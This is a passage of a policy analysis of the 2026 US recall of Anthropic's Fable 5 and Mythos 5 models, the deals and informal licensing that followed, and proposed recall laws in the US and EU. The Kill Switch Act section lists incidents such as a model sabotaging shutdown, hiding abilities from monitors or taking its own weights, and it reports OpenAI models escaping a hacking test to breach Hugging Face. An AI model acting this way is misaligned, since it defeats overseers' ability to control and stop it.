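Anthropic published a list of commitments on 30 June. Lutnick described the company's side of the agreement in a letter the same day, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The two accounts overlap but differ.

| Subject | What Anthropic announced | What Lutnick wrote |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, with staff to help the government's testers, if a model "materially" advances abilities relevant to national security | Anthropic will work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models" |
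| Jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Quick investigation of significant cases; new safeguards shared for independent testing | Anthropic will "proactively detect and address security risks" |
| Misuse | Notice of significant patterns of misuse; reports on attackers shared before publication | Anthropic will report "any malicious activity" |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power | Not in the passages quoted |
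| Industry rules | Work on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing | "Protocols and standards", as above |

Lutnick's version is broader. He wrote of early access to future models in general and expected to hear of any malicious activity. Anthropic had promised early access only to models that advance the frontier in sensitive areas, and had promised to report only *significant* misuse. Hundreds of millions of people use Anthropic's products, so some of them probably do something malicious every day, and the company could hardly report every case to the government. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", and a dispute over what Anthropic had promised might give him a reason to do so.

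The commitments also grew during the talks. In the letter of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of the "Covered Models", Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Four days later, the agreement also covered future models. Anthropic may have offered this freely, but Fable 5 was still offline at the time.

Much of the rest was not new. Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and a person close to the company told Reuters that this had included tests of Fable 5. The announcement described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The new parts seem to be the research teams, the computing power and wider access, which now covers safeguards as well as models. Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide or for how long.

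Anthropic also announced measures that it did not present as commitments to the government. It invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. It started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

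### Safety requirements and bargaining power

Anthropic blocked the jailbreak technique in Amazon's report, had somebody independent check the fix, and promised to handle the next report faster. The first two steps were the remedy if the jailbreak was the problem, and the promise fit officials' complaints about how Anthropic had handled this report.

Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence in explaining both the order and its removal. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that his department had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. It is unclear what had reduced these risks. None of the commitments Anthropic published involves checking customers' identity or nationality, so a Chinese intelligence officer who could have opened an account on 11 June could presumably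 have opened one on 1 July. The classifier might have reduced the risk from Fable 5, since better safeguards would make the model less useful to such a person. It would not help with Mythos 5, which is protected by careful selection of customers, and the formal controls on that selection ended on 30 June.

The promises about future models, research staff and computing power go well beyond repairing Fable 5. They may still be good policy, since testing before release can find dangers that a developer has missed, and CAISI would need staff and computing power to do it well. But the jailbreak did not make these promises necessary. The government could have asked for them in May, though it had more leverage in June, when it controlled whether Anthropic could sell its best product.

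Two things suggest that this was not simply extortion. Anthropic had long supported government testing, and on 30 June it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers, so it may have given up little that it wanted to keep. Officials also did not insist on everything they had reportedly asked for. One had told The Washington Post that the administration wanted a full account of everyone who had received Mythos, but that demand does not appear in the passages of the letters that reporters quoted or in Anthropic's list.

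Still, personal relations seem to have mattered more than they should in a decision about safety. In September an Axios reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered, and explained, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The same week Brown appeared beside Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers and praised a post by Trump about data centres. Even if Brown was better than Amodei at explaining the technical facts, a classifier works equally well whoever presents it. A company with the same classifier and a less agreeable negotiator might have waited longer.

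Outsiders can't settle how much each factor counted, because the two sides agreed the terms in private. Lutnick's letters became public because reporters obtained them. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) could say only that the company had addressed "undisclosed risks" before Mythos 5 returned. The Atlantic Council points out that the Commerce Department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but in this case left no clear guidance for the next AI company. By contrast, Italy's data-protection authority published the conditions OpenAI had to meet in 2023 before ChatGPT could come back.

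### The price of 18 days

The recall kept everyone, including attackers, from using Fable 5 for 18 days. That protected people only against attacks that would have been possible with Fable 5 but not with other available models. Moussouris wrote that China's developers "kept right at it with GPT-5.5 and other highly capable models". She gave no evidence that they did, but those models were available.

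Anthropic could also have trained the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, as it did with the biology classifier in August. The recall probably made the company work faster, and it may have led to some of the commitments on testing and reporting. But the fix can't all be attributed to the recall, because Anthropic might have blocked a minor jailbreak within a few weeks anyway.

The direct harm to most customers was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 remained available as a substitute. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that the models disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure, but that passage gives no example of serious damage. The loss was probably greater for organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Each week without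 it gave attackers more time to find the same flaws first, and partners outside the United States were still waiting in July.

Allied governments also learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 as a reason not to rely too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for European AI systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) judged that the US government's reversals were "not a win for security" and that their unpredictability was bad for investors.

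Judging by the public evidence, the recall improved safety little relative to the harm it caused. The officials did not have this evidence on 12 June, and any authority that acts quickly on uncertain reports will sometimes withdraw a model that turns out to be fairly safe. Such a mistake does little harm if the recall ends as soon as somebody has checked the report. This recall continued for 15 days after Anthropic's engineers first met officials in Washington, and neither side has explained how much of that time was spent testing the models and how much was spent agreeing the terms.

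## Recall as an unwritten threat since July 2026

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, he reserved the right to reimpose them. No second order had become public by early December. (One could exist, because "is informed" letters are private, but a recall of a popular model would be hard to hide.) But the first order probably influenced other companies even while it was in force, and in October a senior official cited it as a warning to the industry.

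### Why companies ask first

An AI company that has finished a new model can release it at once or first show it to officials and wait for their reaction. Waiting costs sales and gives competitors time, but a sudden recall costs more. In a hypothetical case, waiting costs the company 12 days of the model's revenue, and a recall would cost the equivalent of 200 days' revenue, including lost customers and a postponed sale of shares. Showing the model to officials first is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a recall by more than 6 percentage points (12 divided by 200).

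The company has to guess that chance. Before June 2026 it would reasonably have guessed close to zero, because no US authority had ever taken a leading model offline. The order against Anthropic raised the estimate for every developer, and an official can raise it again just by making a remark to a reporter. If all the leading developers decide to ask first, the result is *de facto licensing*, in which they need permission in practice although no law requires it.

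The threat can weaken if officials never act on it again. It also stops working if approval gives no protection. By Anthropic's account, this happened with Fable 5, when officials approved the launch and then recalled the model three days later. A company that believes approval won't protect it has less reason to ask informally and more reason to want an explicit approval, preferably a public one that officials would be embarrassed to reverse.

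### A voluntary review with secret rules

Ten days before the recall, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the review with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and choose with them which "trusted partners" will get the model early.

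The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer whose model is near the secret threshold can therefore find out whether the model counts only by asking. The 30-day period also comes before the release to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer than a month.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and one unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes.

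Under section 3(c) of the order, which is supposed to reassure companies, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing system for new models. But this limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5(a) expressly preserves their powers under other laws. When Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic, he contradicted the administration's message but not the wording of the order. A company also cannot go to court over officials turning the voluntary review into a compulsory one, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights under the order.

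According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to make the review compulsory, and courts would quickly have blocked an executive order that lacked this authority. But if companies comply because they fear a recall, there is no licensing rule for a court to strike down.

In early August an official said the review framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. The large companies have read it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. This is the wrong way round for safety, because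 officials can still recall a hosted model if the review misses something, but they cannot recall an open-weight model after its release.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned to open them to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which also cites an Axios report of 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad one.

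OpenAI complied reluctantly, saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that companies now faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals, as quoted by PYMNTS.

On the day of the announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had actually created an involuntary approval system, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion and was certain that OpenAI had taken note of how Anthropic was treated.

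OpenAI very likely had the recall in mind, but we don't know what it would have done without it. The executive order had already invited companies to preview their models and choose partners with the government. OpenAI also had a contract with the Pentagon, and may have thought a short delay was worth accepting to keep good relations with an important customer. But it gave up a launch plan it had already made and complained about it publicly, two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best product offline. The recall probably made it harder for OpenAI to say no, though we can't tell how much harder from a single case.

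A limited preview is also much less disruptive than a recall, because no customers lose a product they have started using. It also lets a few partners look for flaws before the public gets access. The threat of a recall may do some good if it leads to this kind of caution. But outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything about GPT-5.6 in those 12 days, or what finding would have made them refuse.

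The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional is usually sympathetic to the administration, but its article *Leviathan Waking* told companies that every leading developer now needs "an explicit green light from the government", whatever the law or the administration's speeches say.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding".

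Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing released by then gave the group power to enforce the accord. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the meeting formally established the group for 120 days and assigned Michael to develop ways for AI companies to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

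The next day, Michael gave the interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, and that the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael's evidence that the threat was real, as summarised in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), was that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and "within two hours" it was under export controls.

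Michael's timing is hard to reconcile with the account from Anthropic's side, in which more than four hours passed between the first demand and Lutnick's letter. He may have been counting from a refusal later that afternoon. Either way, he presented the recall as the consequence of not cooperating, which implied a threat without specifying what cooperation would involve next time.

His two roles conflict. He wants companies to tell him about jailbreaks, but he has also said that a company that handles one badly can lose its right to sell the model. A developer that finds a flaw in its own product may well decide to fix it quietly. The threat that leads companies to ask before releasing a model may therefore discourage them from reporting problems afterwards, when officials most need to know.

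The task force seems to have recognised this. In October it warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. In November its officials advised government agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. An unnamed official said the agencies' existing standards might deter companies from sharing important information. This was only advice, and limiting liability for an incident would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

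The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It is meant to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, particularly misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). AI developers are not its main target, but it could make it easier to act on Michael's remark about enforcement.

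On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls are due and a board committee should have met to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, but it would have to consider whether Michael would regard this as a failure to cooperate.

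### Private tips as a trigger

Officials can credibly threaten a recall only if they hear about dangerous models. In June they heard from Amazon, whose chief executive was already speaking to the White House about something else. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* concludes that, without a standard process, the future of AI may depend on "who can get the government's attention first".

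Heads of large cloud companies, banks and defence contractors can easily get that attention. A university researcher with the same evidence might write to the developer, or to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and wait for a reply. So the same jailbreak could lead to a software fix or a worldwide recall, depending on who found it.

Companies that report a model also have interests of their own.

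| Who reports | What they are likely to know | What they may gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | How to test a model and where safeguards usually fail | The other company's customers, or time to catch up | Officials applying the same standard to its own models |
| An investor | The developer's plans and internal problems | Influence over the developer; protection for its other businesses | The value of its stake |
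| A customer or cloud partner | How the model behaves in daily use | Protection from attacks; a better position in contract talks | A product that it uses or sells |

Amazon belongs in all three rows, so its motives are hard to read. A company that was only a rival would have clearer motives but be more dangerous to rely on. If Anthropic is right that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, a company that looks for one in a particular model will usually find it. If five models are equally vulnerable and a developer with good contacts tests only its strongest competitor's, officials will receive one accurate report and may conclude that this model is unusually dangerous. They can avoid this mistake by running the same test on the other four.

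Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Axios that the referee must be separate from the players and that regulation should never come from industry. But it would be a mistake to stop listening to companies.

 

Rivals and customers employ many of the people best able to find a flaw, and the government has few of its own. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, reports that the recently renamed CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A competitor's report can be true even if it is self-serving. The vehicle safety regulator can safely accept complaints from anyone because its own investigators check them before it demands anything.

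AI has no equally secure check. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials there could change or suppress the staff's findings, but others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money. If the same office hears the tips, reviews the tests and bargains with the companies, a weak tip about an unpopular company may pass review too easily.

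Officials could take simple precautions, such as asking for tips in writing, requiring the sender to disclose any financial interest, and showing the evidence to the developer immediately. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to Axios that an agency with technical expertise should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Officials would then depend less on unsolicited tips.

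### Jawboning and the courts

Three Supreme Court cases set most of the law on jawboning, and all three concern the First Amendment.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship.

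In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, to proceed with its lawsuit against Maria Vullo, New York's former chief financial regulator. The NRA claimed that Vullo had privately offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use their power over a company to coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. Courts consider factors including the official's authority, the wording, and whether the company understood it as a threat. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

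In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users objected that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this was coercion, because it found that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. The platforms had their own rules and had often applied them before officials got involved, so the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the removals or would cause more.

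Under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, a threat can be unlawful even if the official never carries it out, and this point favors AI companies. Michael's remarks would matter to a court even though the Commerce Department issues export-control letters and he does not. A letter from a single senator, like the one that preceded Gemma's removal from Google's testing site, would probably count for less, since a senator acting alone can do little to punish a company.

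But these cases protect speech, and an official who asks a company to delay a model because it is good at hacking is not obviously trying to suppress speech. The company would have a stronger case if officials demanded changes to the model's political answers, or punished it for criticising them. In March 2026 the White House itself asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to alter content for "partisan or ideological agendas" (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). Even if Congress did so, officials could still press a company to hold back a model for security reasons.

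It is also hard to find someone who is both able and willing to sue. The developer knows exactly what officials said, but it needs their goodwill for its next release. Its customers have less to lose, but under *Murthy* they would have to prove that the government, rather than the company's own caution, kept the model from them. OpenAI's customers could have cited its public statement that it was acting at the government's request, but they would have had only 12 days to sue before approval of the broad launch left a court with little to decide. If a company describes the same delay as its own choice, its customers have almost no case.

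### For and against an informal power

Speed is the usual argument for keeping the power informal. The June recall was far quicker than any vehicle investigation. Officials may also need secrecy, because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, and publishing the test for hacking ability would help developers prepare their models for it. A third argument is flexibility. Models improve so fast that a written threshold may soon be out of date, and officials who can negotiate may settle for a 12-day preview where a rigid rule would require a ban.

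The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president holding the power alone and in secret. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

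The James Madison Institute worries that conditions for approval will grow, because an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can begin with reasonable safety demands and move on to what a model is allowed to say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register in June that government involvement in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. In October, he argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

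These are mostly warnings about what could happen. There is no public evidence that officials have demanded political changes to a model in return for approving it, though a private demand would leave little evidence. The August ruling on the Pentagon's supply chain label gives the fear of retaliation some basis, even though the government won the related case in September.

Speed is the least convincing argument for informality, because a law can also allow fast action, as the Food and Drug Administration's powers over medical devices show. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the questions in a classified test, but a poor reason to withhold who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it. Hyperdimensional points out that when the FDA rejects a drug company's product, the company gets written reasons and several levels of appeal.

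The need for flexibility is harder to dismiss, since nobody knows which abilities will be dangerous a year from now, but the National Security Agency could keep updating its threshold under a published procedure. Without one, each company has to work out the rules from what happened to others and what officials tell it in private. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford staff in Washington to do this. A small developer may release its model before learning that officials expected a call.

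## Putting the power into law, and what AI companies lobby for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials take an AI model off the market. It sets out who may demand a recall, what they have to do first and how the company can respond. The United States had no comparable law when it took Fable 5 offline. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to create one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding federal rules.

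### Recall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats *AI systems*, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, separately from *general-purpose AI models*, such as the model a chatbot runs on.

Article 3 defines the recall of a system as any measure meant to get it returned to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The definition of recall suits hosted products well, because a company disables their use when it stops answering requests. The Act also refers to recalling and withdrawing models, presumably in the same sense, but defines the terms only for systems.

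National authorities deal with most systems under Article 79. An authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country and must tell the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states have to follow it. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

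For general-purpose models, only the Commission can enforce the Act, mostly through a department called the AI Office. A case would run roughly as follows, from suspicion to recall:

1. The AI Office hears of a danger. Developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents, companies that build on a model can complain, and a panel of independent scientists can send a formal alert.
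2. The office asks the developer for documents. If these don't settle the matter, or if the scientists have raised the alarm, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and even to source code (Article 92).
3. Officials may talk to the developer before going further. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case (Article 93).
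4. Otherwise the Commission tells the developer the exact grounds for the measure it plans, and normally gives it at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards (Article 94).
5. The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

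A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million if it refused the Commission's request, so the request is effectively a demand. But the Commission can't switch a model off itself, and its request covers only the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI blocked Italian users in 2023.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means that a recall, the harshest measure, requires the least evidence. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, but a developer facing a recall would certainly raise the point.

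The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them against Fable 5 in June. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. No recall of a general-purpose model under Article 93 seems to have become public by early December 2026, nor any national recall of a leading chatbot under Article 79. Four months is little time for a procedure with this many steps, so the absence of known recalls is almost no evidence of whether the Commission would use its power. A developer would normally get two weeks just to respond, which is nearly as long as the whole US recall of Fable 5.

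### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to restrict or shut down a model. The posted text has two main parts.

One part would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The framework's milder measures include slowing a model down, disabling one ability and moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no access to the companies' servers,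 so each company would have to carry out an order itself.

The other part is the emergency power. The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could issue an order on determining that one of these "covered incidents" has occurred:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
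- The model hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The Secretary has to "determine" that an incident has happened, but the bill sets no standard of proof for this. It does not require clear evidence, or even evidence that the incident more likely than not occurred. Because the incident must already have happened, a credible warning that a model is about to cause one would not be enough for an order.

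The June recall, the only one in the US so far, would probably have fallen outside this power. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, and the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Even if a real attacker had used the same jailbreak, the model would have been doing what its user asked. An official might argue that the attacker's goal was one the developer "did not intend", but the bill's examples all involve models acting on their own, which seems to be the danger its sponsors had in mind.

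The bill may not cover its sponsors' own example either. Days before they introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had broken out of a test of hacking ability and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's exclusion for testing might apply, though a lawyer could argue that it ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment". But one of the models was unreleased, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, and the bill applies only to companies that make "such technology" available to others.

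The thresholds have a similar gap. The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, the developer of a new model isn't covered, because that model earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic disabled it. The sponsors presumably meant a company's whole AI business, and the Secretary could correct the definitions by rule, but until then a developer would have an obvious defence.

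A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in September. Still, the company would have a better chance in court than under export controls, because the bill doesn't exempt the department from the Administrative Procedure Act.

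After a hearing, ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or up to $360 million if it refused to comply for as long as the June recall lasted. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

AI safety campaign groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), support the bill. ARI had criticised the June order, although it accepts that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations. Its president, Brad Carson, said the decision did not meet the standard of a "clear, rules-based process", according to MeriTalk.

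Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes the bill, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyberattack, and that companies might do just enough to meet its standard and stop competing on safety. The first objection is partly right. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if officials are to order an emergency shutdown. But a company that has built and tested the means to shut down a model can use them without waiting for an order, and this may be the more useful part of the bill.

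Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The posted text has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had written most or all of it before they heard about the incident. In August the tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation and recorded no step after its introduction. No later vote seems to have been reported.

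### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would leave its use to the developers. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. His bill would make a recall technically possible, but a government that wanted one would still have to persuade the developer or find another law.

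A more ambitious Senate draft came from talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give AI companies a *duty of care*, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of these steps and send in government auditors. The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model's release, and a company could challenge the decision there. Reuters attributed these terms to a Senate aide and lobbyists in a story that Ya Libnan reprinted as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The story mentions blocking *releases*, so it is unclear whether the draft would cover models already in use.

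The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This is known as *preemption*, and it could be valuable to an AI company because one federal standard would replace several state ones. Stan (2026) also reported that the draft combines a new federal power with limits on the states, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before they could sell them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

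Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September none of the Senate's AI bills had a date for a vote. Trump had just said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. For recalls, those powers mainly mean using export controls, and the legal basis for doing so is doubtful.

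### Three reforms from the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, proposed changes aimed directly at the problems of the June order.

The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a deployed model, and Congress to write them into law. It says the criteria should name the abilities that trigger a review, distinguish a bug that a company can patch from a national security emergency, and set a notice period and a way to appeal. The Council wanted the administration to include such criteria in its voluntary review framework, but the White House didn't publish the framework.

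The think tank also wants Congress to define what each agency may do. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would examine models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which sent the June letter, could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding by CAISI. The cybersecurity agency CISA would supply information on threats. This would separate the people who judge the evidence from those who give the order, but CAISI would need more money and, as the think tank notes, a confirmed director. The think tank warns that companies may stop telling CAISI about problems if their disclosures can lead to a ban, so the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

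Under the remaining reform, which covers emergencies, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before ordering a company to suspend public access to a model. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

| | June 2026 order | EU AI Act, for models | AI Kill Switch Act | Atlantic Council |
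|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Officials' own assessment, unpublished | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate"; normally follows an evaluation | Secretary determines that an incident has occurred; no standard of proof | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm |
| Reasons given | General risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Exact grounds, to the developer | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Finding sent to Congress within 48 hours |
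| Scope | Every foreign person; in practice every user | From restrictions to recall, in the EU | Proportionate to the incident, up to shutdown | Public criteria, with a way to narrow an order |
| Appeal | Licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | Hearing, after the measure if urgent; EU courts | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Process to be set in the criteria |
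| Time limit | None | None | None | 30 days, renewable with new evidence |

Each alternative would have required officials to explain more than they did in June, but none would necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. The June recall lasted 18 days, so an order with a 30-day limit would not have expired before Lutnick lifted the controls. Under the Kill Switch Act, Anthropic could have petitioned immediately, but the Secretary could have denied the petition by not responding. If the first order had lapsed after a week unless an agency like CAISI confirmed the danger, officials would have been under more pressure to check the report quickly.

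The Atlantic Council's evidence requirement would probably have prevented the June order, because nobody publicly claimed that Fable 5 was causing broad harm. On the public evidence, that would have been the right result. But the requirement could also block a necessary recall. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, officials would have to wait until harm had begun. Requiring a finding of serious and *imminent* harm would be better, although officials could more easily interpret that test too broadly.

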